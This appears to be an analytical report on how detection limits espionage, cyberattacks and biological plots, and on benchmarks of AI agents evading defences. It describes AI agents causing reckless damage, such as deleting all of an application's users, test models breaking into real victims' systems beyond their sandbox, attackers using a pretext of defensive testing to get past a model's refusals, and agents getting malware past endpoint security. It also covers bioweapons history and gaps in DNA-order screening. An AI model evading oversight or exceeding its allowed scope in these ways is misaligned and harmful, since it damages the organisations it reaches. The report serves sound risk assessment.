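Detection can end espionage partway through, so classifying each case as stopped or not stopped hides much of its effect. Suppose a spy plans to read a company's mail for a year. If defenders remove him on day 122, the median for espionage in Mandiant's cases, they prevent two-thirds of the planned reading. They may prevent far less of the harm if he took the most valuable documents in the first week. AI could worsen this problem by letting spies find and copy what they want quickly. Spies would then need less stealth, because they would have less to lose from being discovered after the theft.

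### When the AI provider notices

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. A few of the attacks succeeded.

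Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September while monitoring how people used its service. It investigated for about ten days, closed the attackers' accounts, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The attackers had passed off their requests as defensive testing for a security firm, so the model's training to refuse harmful requests had not prevented the campaign.

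Each targeted organisation sees only the activity on its own network, which may look minor. An AI provider can see the same customer working on 30 targets and can cut off all 30 attacks by closing the accounts. Anthropic still noticed too late for the organisations whose systems the attackers had already entered.

The small number of successful break-ins doesn't give an estimate of C or U. Some attempts may have failed because of the targets' defences, and others because Anthropic closed the accounts first. Claude's technical mistakes also hindered the attackers, as it sometimes overstated what it had found or claimed to have login details that didn't work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its monitoring works, and it can report only the campaigns it finds.

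This kind of detection doesn't work when attackers run an open-weight model on machines they control, because the developer never receives the requests. A company that rents out the machines might know who the customer is, but it normally couldn't see what the customer asks the model. The attacker may have to use a less capable model, so leaving a monitored service can lower C while raising U.

Suppose the provider would stop half of a group's attacks and the targets' own defences would stop half of the rest, so a quarter would get through. If the group switched to an equally capable open-weight model, half would get through against the same defences. A test of how well a model gets past endpoint defences would not measure this difference.

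Attackers can also buy access to a proprietary model from an illegal reseller. The provider still receives their requests, but through someone else's account, which may mix many customers' requests. The provider can close the account, but the attacker may move to another.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's November 2026 findings

The NCSC has since reported AI-assisted attacks that were often not visible to any provider. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, described a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency attributed much of the growth to widely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access.

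The agents worked faster than human attackers without such tools, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. They did not exploit new kinds of weakness, and their tools offered only what a typical attacker could already get. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, adds that some attacks caused downtime, while others gained a foothold that agents or people could use for further work.

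The NCSC said good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Much of that practice is hardening, such as fixing known weaknesses and protecting passwords and keys, which lowers C. For these attacks, a hardened test network without responders may be more informative than an easy network with responders, because most victims could have kept the intruder out.

The agency also called the agents' activity noisy and easy to detect, and warned that future tools might focus more on stealth. Yet some of the attacks succeeded despite being easy to detect.

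Verizon's findings are similar, though its cases end in October 2025, almost a year before the rise that the NCSC described. Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) reports that the median attacker in Verizon's AI data had researched or used AI help with 15 documented techniques. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly automating and expanding the use of techniques that defenders already knew how to detect.

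### Attacks missing from the records

Every dataset omits undetected attacks. Many also omit attacks that defenders stopped early, because a company whose software removes an intruder within a minute has little reason to hire Mandiant, call the police or claim on its insurance. The two omissions bias estimates of U in opposite directions.

Suppose 1,000 intruders could all complete their attacks if nobody interfered. Endpoint defences stop 600 within minutes, 300 finish before their victims notice, and 100 finish without anyone ever finding out. The true U is 40%. An incident-response firm that investigated only the 300 would conclude that defenders never stop an attack in time and put U at 100%. A software company that counted the 600 attacks it stopped and the 300 known to have finished would put U at 33%. Combining the two companies' records would still miss the 100 attacks that nobody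 found.

Discovery times have a similar problem, because an intrusion enters the statistics only when somebody finds it. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise in its median discovery time from 11 to 14 days largely to intruders who stay hidden for longer. But the median would also rise if defenders got better at finding old intrusions that they would previously have missed. A larger share of victims now find intrusions themselves, which is consistent with this explanation.

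Investigators sometimes can't tell when an intrusion began. Kutscher describes malware that stayed in place for nearly 400 days, while companies commonly keep their logs for only 90 days. At the Illinois research centre, only 54% of the reports on successful attacks gave a start time.

The NCSC's and Verizon's evidence on AI has the same bias, because noisy agents are more likely than quiet ones to appear in their records. The agents they know about may therefore be easier to detect than the ones they missed.

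## How often detection stops biological plots

Researchers have reconstructed only a handful of biological plots in enough detail to tell who noticed what, and when, which is too few to estimate U for biological attacks. In the two best-documented group plots, local people noticed the effects almost at once, but investigators learned the cause only after police looked into the groups' other crimes.

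### A century of cases

In *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, Carus (1998) searched public sources for every alleged attempt to misuse biological agents in the twentieth century. The 2001 revision covers 269 allegations. He could confirm 180, leaving aside covert action by governments.

| Confirmed cases | Terrorists | Criminals | Other or unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtained and used an agent | 5 | 16 | 0 | 21 |
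| Obtained one only | 3 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Showed interest | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Threat or hoax | 13 | 29 | 95 | 137 |

Eight terrorist groups obtained an agent, and five of them used it or tried to. Five out of eight is not a reliable estimate of U. Most of these groups could not have done much harm with what they had, and as far as Carus could establish, only one of the five hurt anybody. The three that did not try to use their agent may have lost interest or run into technical trouble, and a group that police broke up before it obtained anything would be in a different row of the table or missing from it. Even without these problems, eight cases would give a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 91%.

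### What people noticed in Oregon and Tokyo

In September 1984, the Rajneeshees, a religious group with a commune in rural Oregon, carried out the only terrorist attack in the survey known to have caused illness. They contaminated food in local restaurants to keep residents from voting in a coming election. At least 751 people fell ill and about 45 went to hospital, but nobody died.

The outbreak was obvious to health officials because the county usually reported fewer than five such cases a year. They considered deliberate contamination but thought it unlikely, according to a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) account quoted in CHDS's *Rajneeshee Bioterror Attack*. The CDC blamed unhygienic food handlers. Food Safety News reports that the local congressman, Jim Weaver, read the investigation's daily printouts, decided that the food handlers could not be the source, and accused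 the group in the House of Representatives four months after the outbreak. He was right, but the authorities took more than a year to establish it. The FBI found matching bacteria in a laboratory on the commune while investigating the group for other crimes.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, had also tried for years to make biological weapons. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) reconstructed that effort in *Aum Shinrikyo*, partly from interviews with imprisoned members. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research, summarises their findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

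In early 1990 the cult released what it hoped was a toxin at several places, including the area around the Japanese parliament. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. That autumn police arrested three of the cult's leaders for fraud over a land purchase. The police did not know about the biological programme, or that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. The cult took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not resume its biological work until 1992, so the arrests delayed that programme by more than a year.

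The next opportunity came in the Kameido district of Tokyo, where the cult had an eight-storey headquarters. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) reports that five residents complained of a foul smell on 29 June 1993. The next day there were 41 complaints, and officials asked to inspect the building, but the cult refused. On 1 July residents made 118 complaints and reported mist coming from the roof. Officials photographed the mist, collected some of the fluid running down the outside of the building, and refrigerated the sample. Under pressure from the neighbours, the cult's leader agreed on 2 July to stop and to leave the building. When officials got inside two weeks later, they found stained walls and no equipment.

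The mist contained anthrax bacteria, but nobody outside the cult knew that until police investigated the cult for the subway attack almost two years later. The public learned of it only in May 1996. The sample stayed in storage until November 1999, when a university laboratory in Arizona received it. The laboratory identified a strain that farmers use to vaccinate animals and that is generally regarded as harmless to healthy people.

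The neighbours ended the release, but if the strain had been dangerous, they would have done so too late to protect anyone living downwind. The authorities already suspected the cult of abducting people but lacked strong evidence, and local officials had no reason to think of biological weapons when they heard about a smell. Bleek argues that the lack of consequences for its earlier actions emboldened the cult.

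Aum failed with biological weapons repeatedly between 1990 and 1993, and none of those failures led the police to the programme. The case is also evidence against the assumption that a biological attacker gets only one try.

### The 2001 letters

In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Doctors in Florida recognised the first case quickly, confirming it on 4 October, about two weeks after the first letters went out. The sender still posted a second batch around 9 October, and four of the five people who died fell ill after that.

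Investigators responded thoroughly to individual cases. A hospital employee in New York died of inhalational anthrax on 31 October 2001 after six days' illness. *Isolated Case of Bioterrorism-related Inhalational Anthrax, New York City, 2001* (Holtz, Ackelsberg and colleagues, 2003) describes how health officials and police interviewed her contacts, searched her belongings, retraced her journeys on public transport and took samples from her co-workers. *Bioterrorism-related Inhalational Anthrax in an Elderly Woman, Connecticut, 2001* (Griffith, Mead and colleagues, 2003) reports a case confirmed on 20 November. Genetic typing matched the woman's infection to the letters, although investigators found no trace of the bacteria in her home. They then found spores on sorting machines at the regional postal facility.

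Linking the infection to a person took much longer. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. If that is right, the sender already worked with anthrax, so a check on purchases would not have stopped him.

### What secrecy costs the attacker

Fear of detection can make an attack less likely to succeed even if nobody is watching, because hiding the work makes it harder. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), who interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists, argues in *Barriers to bioweapons* that this has seriously handicapped covert programmes.

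She argues that much of the knowledge the work requires is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and by working beside someone who already has it, and can't fully write it down. Programmes make progress when they share this knowledge freely, but one that must avoid notice splits the work up, tells people little about its purpose and discourages them from talking. A scientist who is stuck may therefore never find out that someone down the corridor has solved the same problem. Her 2014 book, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, presents this as a direct conflict between preventing detection and producing knowledge.

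Secrecy can also lead programmes to choose trusted people over competent ones. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes how Iraq replaced competent scientists with loyal ones, and how a dentist came to run one of South Africa's facilities because the programme's head trusted him. Unqualified people can then use the secrecy to hide their failures. Philip Egert, reviewing her book in Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, adds that Aum lost know-how when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons.

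In the earlier formula, hiding raises U and lowers C. This changes how one judges the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons. Most analysts regret that the treaty drove the remaining programmes underground, where they are harder to find. In her reply to the reviewers, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts this but counts the damage that secrecy did to those programmes as a benefit.

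The Soviet Union complicates this argument because it signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly produced biological weapons by the ton. But it was large enough to have its experienced weapons scientists train new ones in secret. Even with scientists from an older facility to train them, the leading civilian virologists at one new Soviet facility needed about five years to learn weapons work, and a small group has no such experts to train it.

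Secrecy and bad management occurred together in the three small programmes she studied (Iraq, South Africa and Aum). The interviewer suggested to her that dictators and cults may simply run laboratories badly, in which case hiding would hinder a better-run group less. She replied that all three programmes had also begun without the right expertise. With three programmes and at least three possible causes, this evidence can't show how much of the failure was due to secrecy.

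### AI advice in place of outside help

If secrecy hinders attackers because it cuts them off from help, an AI model that gives scientific advice could restore some of that help. It could raise U even without advising on how to hide, because attackers would consult fewer outsiders who might become suspicious of their questions.

Suppose a group needs to consult five outsiders, and each has a 15% chance of becoming suspicious and alerting the police. The group has a 44% chance of getting through all five conversations without being reported. If a model can answer three of the questions, only two conversations remain and that chance rises 1.6-fold, to 72%, even if the model's answers are no better than the outsiders' would have been. A leader could also choose people for loyalty more easily if AI made up for some of the skills they lacked, or could manage with a smaller team.

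Uplift trials are poorly suited to measuring this. In the Los Alamos pilot, experts helped participants who got stuck, including those without AI. That was sensible for a study of laboratory skill, but it gave the comparison group outside help that a secretive attacker would have to do without.

The gain also depends on the model's provider not noticing. An attacker who asks a monitored service instead of several people leaves fewer possible witnesses, but the service keeps logs of the questions.

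The main objection is that advice doesn't replace practice. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the Aum research, said at its launch that biological work takes a "hands-on feel", whereas suitably trained people can make chemical weapons by following a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Belgian researcher who spent a year in a New York laboratory mastering a single technique, then couldn't reproduce it at home. A chatbot seems unlikely to do better than a year beside experts. She also points out that novices can't tell whether a tool's suggestion is feasible, or whether a failure came from the tool's advice or their own mistake.

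Others expect language models to be more helpful. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, says that the models can help people troubleshoot and can substitute for knowledge that used to take decades of experience to gain. The novice trials described earlier don't settle whether this is right.

The objection is strong for C, and it also affects U. A group that has to teach itself by trial and error needs more time, which makes it more likely to be discovered. If the chance of discovery is 2% a month, a one-year project has a 78% chance of staying hidden and a three-year project 48%. AI that shortened the learning would therefore help an attacker stay hidden, but AI that only answered questions might not shorten the slowest and most exposed part of the work.

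### Purchase checks

Purchase monitoring can influence an attacker who never places an order. Bleek writes that Aum avoided legitimate suppliers of bacteria, presumably because it feared that investigators could trace a purchase after an attack. The cult ended up with a harmless strain, though nobody can say whether it would have done better by buying from a legitimate supplier.

US rules cover listed pathogens and toxins more broadly than synthetic DNA. Anyone who holds, uses or transfers one on the official list must register with the government, whoever funds the work. For synthetic DNA, Batalis described a 2024 federal framework that had suppliers attest to screening both the order and the customer, but only for federally funded research. According to the Belfer Center, US rules still don't bind the whole private market, so screening remains largely voluntary for privately funded orders.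 Many large suppliers screen these orders anyway.

The Belfer Center wants all customers screened and wants suppliers to report those who fail a legitimacy check. Reporting might matter more for U, because refusing an order delays the buyer, but reporting it may also start an investigation.

Reporting a suspicious customer can help even after a supplier's checks have failed to stop a shipment. In 1995, an American supplier sent a dangerous pathogen to Larry Wayne Harris, then became suspicious and alerted the authorities, who recovered it. Carus notes that investigators found no evidence that Harris planned to harm anyone. Congress tightened the rules on pathogen transfers the following year.

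Published audits of DNA screening have found serious gaps. In an FBI-approved test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed orders that good screening should have caught, and 36 of 38 suppliers filled them.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025), a Microsoft-led study published in *Science*, found that screening software missed many AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins. The team told the software's makers before publishing, and the makers issued patches. The patched tools flagged, on average, about 97% of the versions that the team judged most likely to work. The team withheld sensitive details from the paper and arranged for an independent body to share them with vetted researchers.

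Neither result measures the chance that purchase checks would stop a plot. The 97% refers to designs on a computer, and nobody had made the proteins to see whether they worked. It also doesn't account for suppliers that don't use such software, or for staff who might turn a customer away for other reasons. The screening task in *ABC-Bench* leaves out such staff too. The MIT result is closer to a real purchase, but it tests only one kind of order, and most of the cases in Carus's survey predate the mail-order DNA industry.

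### Police and intelligence

Police have mostly discovered biological plots while investigating something else. They found the Oregon group's laboratory during an inquiry into its other crimes, and Aum's programme after a chemical attack. Arrests for fraud had interrupted Aum in 1990.

An exception is R.I.S.E., a group that two young men formed in Chicago. Carus writes that they aimed to kill most of the human race so that it could start over. Recruits informed on them, and police arrested the founders in 1972 before the group released anything.

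The chance that somebody informs on a plot depends on how many people know about it. Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, but only about a dozen in the inner circle carried out attacks. Many who staffed its production facilities probably didn't know what the facilities were for. The dozen had good reason to keep quiet, since they had committed serious crimes and the cult had killed a man who tried to leave.

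American intelligence officials also failed to notice Aum at all, despite its open hostility to the United States. Carus blames their refusal to take bioterrorism seriously.

If plots come to light mainly through a group's other offences, a group that breaks no other laws is much harder to find. Aum committed murder, fraud and abduction for years, and the police still did not find its biological programme. A single person with no accomplices and no record would give the police less to go on, and AI might make such a person more capable without making them easier to detect. However, police and intelligence agencies have reasons not to publicise the plots they stop, and may charge the plotters with a lesser offence, so the public record probably understates their effectiveness.

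### Disease surveillance

How much biosurveillance can limit the harm after a release depends on whether the disease spreads between people. If it doesn't, early recognition won't reduce the number of people exposed, but it will get them treated sooner. If it does, speed matters a great deal. When cases double every four days, officials who recognise an outbreak after 12 days face eight times the original number of cases, and those who recognise it after 24 days face 64 times the original number.

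Natural outbreaks give the best evidence on how quickly biological threats are detected. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response to public health threats in five countries* (Bochner and colleagues, 2023) covers 41 outbreaks and other health threats. Health services detected just over half of them within seven days of their start.

Recognizing an outbreak is useful only if a response follows. Health authorities knew about the virus that causes COVID-19 by the beginning of January 2020, and by March it had reached nearly every country. The Belfer Center calls American outbreak detection too reactive because it often identifies a threat after it has begun to spread. The center recommends monitoring wastewater and air, and making wider use of genetic sequencing that can detect unfamiliar pathogens. Batalis adds that responsibility for surveillance in the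 United States is split among many agencies.

The historical attacks also show that doctors and health officials may recognise an illness without realising that it was caused deliberately. In Oregon, more than a year passed before the outbreak was recognised as a crime. In Kameido, some residents reported nausea, vomiting and loss of appetite, which are not typical of anthrax, and nobody looked for the disease at the time. Takahashi and colleagues surveyed 39 medical facilities near the building by telephone in 1999, and none recalled a case of anthrax or an unexplained serious respiratory illness. The 2001 letters were easier to recognise as an attack, partly because some stated what they contained.

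### A very small sample

U applies only to capable attackers, and only the Oregon group and the sender of the letters clearly qualify. Nobody stopped either before people fell ill. Two out of two is compatible with a true U anywhere from 22% to 100%.

The two are also a biased sample, because we know they were capable only from their success. When police break up a plot early, there is no such evidence. The founders of R.I.S.E. might well have failed even if the police had not intervened, in which case their arrest has no bearing on U. Some successful attacks may also have gone unnoticed. Carus found several would-be murderers who chose a biological agent because they hoped the death would look natural, and any such killings that fooled the doctors would be missing from every survey.

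Even the record of known cases changes as researchers investigate further. Carus first thought that only three of 12 terrorist cases dated from the 1990s, but further research raised this to 19 of 27. Bleek writes that apparently nobody had questioned Aum's key members in detail about their biological work before Danzig's team visited them, because the Japanese authorities were more interested in the chemical weapons that had killed people.

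## How well AI agents avoid notice when they attack

A test without defenders measures uplift correctly only if AI does not change an attacker's chance of being stopped. To check this, researchers would have to test the same attackers, with and without AI, against the same defenders, and no published study appears to have done so. The nearest evidence in biology is Amazon's plan-writing trial, in which AI did not materially reduce the estimated chance of being stopped, and *ABC-Bench*, in which agents had weak results on DNA screening.

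There is more evidence on cyberattacks, nearly all of it from 2026. AI agents tend to be noisy when nobody mentions stealth, and one was noisy even after researchers told it to be stealthy. But cheap models with written guidance got malicious programs past endpoint defences in most attempts.

### Evasion has lagged behind other skills

In September 2026, Irregular worked with OpenAI to compare GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. One of Irregular's test suites, the Atomic Challenges, has 22 short tasks in three groups. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* says that one group, Evasion, includes avoiding detection by existing security and monitoring tools.

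| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: Evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Challenges on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

The newer model was much better at carrying out attacks but hardly any better at evading detection. If the same were true in real attacks, C would be higher for the newer model and U would be about the same, so undefended tests would rank the two models correctly.

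The Evasion score is based on few tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once and averaged 100% in the other two groups, so the two tasks it never solved must both be Evasion tasks. If the three groups are about the same size, Evasion has seven tasks, and the model solved the other five 73% of the time. Its 52% Evasion score could therefore reflect two very hard tasks more than a general weakness. Reliably solving one of those two would raise the group's average by 14 percentage points.

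How evasion compares with other skills also depends on which tasks the test builders choose. In early 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues used challenges from the same company, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best at operational security. In the 2026 suite, much stronger models do worst at evasion. Models have not become worse at hiding since then, so the two sets of challenges probably differ in difficulty.

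### Getting past the software on one machine

*BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower skill with many more runs. The researchers gave AI agents a ready-made malicious program to get running on a Windows machine protected by a commercial endpoint security product. A run passed if the product neither blocked nor shut down the program and the researchers could use the program to control the machine. Five lightweight models each tried every combination of six products and three programs once, for a total of 90 runs.

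The agents passed in 71 of the 90 runs, or 79%. Without an agent's help, the programs got through in only three of the 18 combinations of product and program. In the other 15 combinations, the agents still passed in 61 of 75 runs, so their high pass rate isn't explained by products that would have let the program through anyway.

As in AISI's cloud exercise, much depended on the defence. The strictest product stopped 10 of its 15 runs, while the weakest stopped none.

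The agents also had a lot of help. They had a library of publicly known evasion methods, an unprotected machine for testing their work, and up to ten rounds of attempts with a report on what had gone wrong. Yuan and colleagues varied this help for the two models that had done best.

| Help given to the two best models | Runs passed |
|---|---|
| Library and detailed reports on failures | 32 of 36 |
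| Library, first attempt only | 28 of 36 |
| Detailed reports, no library | 22 of 36 |

The first-attempt result is probably the closest to a real intrusion, because a failed attempt may alert the victim. Removing the library lowered the pass rate more than removing the extra attempts, which suggests that these models depended on methods other people had worked out. Without the library, they still passed in 61% of runs. Stronger models might need it less, but Yuan and colleagues tested only cheap models.

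A run can pass even if the security product flags the program, because Yuan and colleagues left alerts out of the score. They did this partly because products don't report alerts consistently and partly because an attacker may not care about an alert that stops nothing. The main check on the protected machine also lasted only about 80 seconds, so a pass doesn't rule out an analyst seeing an alert and disconnecting the machine ten minutes later. The benchmark measures how often software stops a program without human help, which is one part of U.

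The comparison between the unaided programs and the agents' versions is about the closest thing here to a measurement of uplift. Someone who can only download a malicious program and run it would get past these products 17% of the time, compared with 79% with an agent. But Yuan and colleagues didn't test people, and an experienced attacker with the same library and feedback might do as well as the agents or better, so the result is better evidence that agents help novices than that they help experts.

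When Yuan and colleagues reran the 71 successful versions one to four weeks later, after giving the products a day to update themselves, 62 still worked. The models' own safeguards made little difference. Agents refused in four of the 90 runs, and one of those runs still passed after 35 refusals.

### Habits when nobody mentions stealth

An agent that can evade detection may not try to. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) tests what agents do by default. Dawson and Wood, both security researchers, had seen AI agents expose themselves or cause needless damage during authorized searches for flaws in real companies' systems. They turned 11 of these incidents into 14 scenarios, each a small web application with a flaw that an agent could demonstrate either cleanly or recklessly.

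They ran eight models through the scenarios and obtained 771 usable runs. A panel of three language models then read the full record of each run, and a majority vote decided whether the agent had committed a stealth failure. Dawson and Wood report three measures:

- The safe success rate is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task and the panel found no stealth failure.
- The reckless solve rate is the share in which the agent solved the task but the panel found a failure.
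- Stealth@Solve is the panel's average stealth score, from 0 to 1, across solved runs.

Agents solved 68.4% of all runs, 43.8% cleanly (the safe success rate) and 24.5% recklessly. The safe success rate has the same form as P = C × U, where C is the solve rate and the share of solved runs that were clean roughly approximates U.

| Model | Solved | Clean, among solved runs | Solved and clean |
|---|---|---|---|
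| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 66% | 53.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 57% | 52.5% |
| GLM 5.2 | 87% | 58% | 50.4% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65% | 63% | 41.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47% | 85% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59% | 61% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 55% | 34.8% |
| Trinity Large | 41% | 85% | 34.8% |

In the paper's results table, the gap between how often a model solves a task and how often it solves it cleanly ranges from 6.1 percentage points for Trinity Large to 39.4 for Kimi K3. The paper's text gives a narrower range, from 12.0 to 36.3.

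The two models that solved the fewest tasks were the cleanest when they succeeded. Dawson and Wood suggest that some models' caution makes them both cleaner and less likely to attempt difficult actions. Alternatively, weaker models may have mostly solved the scenarios in which the obvious approach was also the clean one. How cleanly agents succeeded varied more between scenarios than between models. In one scenario, every run succeeded cleanly. In another, agents succeeded in 70% of runs but never cleanly. In four scenarios, no model ever succeeded cleanly.

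This variation also affects the best score. Dawson and Wood repeated some runs to replace failed ones, and Claude Opus 4.8 ended up with more runs in the scenarios where it did well. If each scenario counted equally, its safe success rate would be about 45% instead of 53.8%, and its lead over Nemotron 3 Ultra would shrink from 14 points to five.

A larger problem is that many of the runs the benchmark fails for poor stealth failed because of careless damage. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted all five of the application's users after it had already found the flag. A professional tester should never do that, and the owner might well notice, but the run would fail even if nobody did. Other failures include leaving a password in a public file, which might hurt the victim without exposing the attacker.

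Some failures could have made the agents easier to detect. When an application started limiting their requests, several agents treated the limit as an obstacle to get around, though it could have been a sign that somebody was watching. Agents also kept testing after they had what they needed, which gives defenders more to notice. The test set-up may have encouraged some of this behavior, because it cut off any command after 30 seconds, while some limits took 60 seconds to clear.

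No security software was monitoring for the agents, so the "stealth" verdicts are the opinions of a panel of three AI models, all of which were also among the eight models tested. The three judges agreed on 88% of runs, which shows that they applied the written criteria consistently. But no human expert checked the verdicts, so an experienced defender might disagree with them.

StealthBench measures agents' default habits, because Dawson and Wood told the agents to investigate the application and recover the flag, and deliberately said nothing about avoiding attention. An attacker could ask for stealth, and a model that did badly on the benchmark might then hide well. Dawson and Wood say that agents had made mistakes that attract attention in real work even under explicit instructions, but the benchmark doesn't test this. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran with its reasoning switched off, so its low score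 is especially poor evidence of what it could do.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026) describes one of the few tests in which an agent was told to be stealthy and also faced an opponent. The attacker, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to work slowly, blend in with normal traffic and avoid leaving evidence, but it scanned the network and guessed passwords so often that it set off thousands of alerts. The researchers acknowledge that their results therefore probably overstate how well their defenders would detect a quieter attacker.

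The paper's headline result is that attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time without defenders and 0% to 55% with them, but the detailed results include several defended runs above 55%. On a network of 30 machines, the attacker captured 20 flags with no defender and between 18 and 21 when an AI agent defended a single machine. In another run, the attacker took control of 11 of 13 machines despite the defender. Across these defended runs and a similar one on a smaller network, success rates were between 60% and 85%.

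A defender with access to every machine reduced the attacker to zero, as did a separate defender on each machine. But besides watching for the attacker, these defenders began by locking the machines down, and on the 30-machine network they made every server unreachable before the attacker could establish itself. A real company that did this would presumably shut out its own staff and customers too. Most of the protection came from a lower C in the formula, so the result provides little information about U.

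The four defended runs on two more realistic networks give more information about detection. One network imitates a company, and the other imitates a pair of organisations in a military exercise. The defender was either Claude Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model meant to run on an organisation's own computers.

| Network | Defender | First detection | Machines lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | – | 11 of 13 |
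| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 2 hours | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | About 20 minutes | 11 of 13 |
| Military | None | – | All |
| Military | Claude Opus 4.6 | 32 minutes | None |
| Military | alias2-mini | Never | None |

The run with the quickest detection also had the worst defensive result. In that run, on the company network, alias2-mini detected the attacker early but failed to protect the most important accounts, and four hours in it locked itself out of the network. On the military network, the same model detected no attacker activity but still had no losses, because that network was already hard to break into.

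Detection clearly helped stop the attack in only one of the four runs. On the military network, Claude Opus 4.6 blocked the attacker 16 minutes after noticing it. The attacker then spent about six hours trying to get around the block and failed. This is a single run, but it suggests that an agent that starts noisily may not be able to recover by hiding later.

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, June 2026) used the same two networks again, but this time the attacker imitated five well-known hacking groups linked to governments. Each imitated group faced each of the two defenders on each network, making 20 runs in total. The attacker compromised the company network in all ten runs there and the military network in none of its ten.

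The results are slightly less clear-cut than those totals suggest. Balassone and colleagues counted one run on the company network as a compromise even though the attacker got no further than two firewalls. They also counted a run on the military network as a successful defence, although the attacker took two machines after the defender's session had ended.

Balassone and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the layout of the networks, since neither the imitated group nor the defender's model changed the outcome. But the two networks also differ in many other ways, and the experiment can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of layout. The researchers also found that changing passwords before the attack helped more than detecting it.

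How quickly defenders noticed the attacker again had little to do with how many machines they lost. They noticed it in seven of the ten runs on the company network and still lost machines in all seven. The fastest detection, after eight minutes, came in the run with the greatest loss, where the attacker took over all 12 machines. Across both networks, the attacker went undetected in four runs, and in one of those it took nothing.

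The attacking agents made little effort to hide. Balassone and colleagues saw no traditional evasion techniques in any run, even though some of the groups the agents were imitating are known for stealth. Yet in eight of the ten runs on the company network, some of the attacker's activity passed through a trusted channel and looked like ordinary administration. A test that measures only deliberate concealment could therefore miss much of what makes an agent hard to detect.

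Both sets of results are dated, because the attacker in every defended run was Claude Opus 4.6, which is well behind the best models of late 2026. The defenders also had advantages that real defenders may lack, including a 30-minute head start on these two networks and administrator access to many of the machines. Each combination usually ran only once.

The researchers also have a commercial interest. Many of them work for Alias Robotics, which developed alias2-mini, and others work for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the two networks. The June paper nevertheless declares no competing interests. The raw results don't favour alias2-mini, which lost about twice as many machines as Claude on the company network. The interest is more apparent in the interpretation, as when *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* concludes that small models like alias2-mini can be competent defenders.

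### When real victims noticed

In 2026, AI models broke into real organisations' systems during several cybersecurity tests that should have been confined to simulated networks. The victims had no warning and were running their normal defences, so these incidents provide evidence about detection.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents, the earliest from April, that the company found in July by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The models had been looking for a hidden flag. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic notified the three victims on 27 July, and neither of the two it reached had noticed anything.

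Anthropic was slow to notice too, although it had complete records of what the models did. In September it disclosed a fourth case, from January, which it had found only in August. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others of similar severity.

Anthropic reports that Claude did not try to conceal evidence of its actions in any of the four cases. The attacks in the first three used basic methods against weakly protected systems. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the victims had some time to notice.

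For victims like these, U may be close to 1 even for an attacker with no skill at evasion, so an undefended test would give nearly the right answer. Anthropic found these cases in its own records, so unlike most incident data, they don't depend on a victim having noticed. But awareness is known for only two victims, and the models reached them partly because they were easy to break into. Better-protected companies might have noticed.

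One of the three attacks was noticed quickly. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, and the registry's own security system detected and removed it after about an hour, which is fast compared with the discovery times in Mandiant's cases. By then, however, 15 real systems had downloaded and run the package, and the model had used login details from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.

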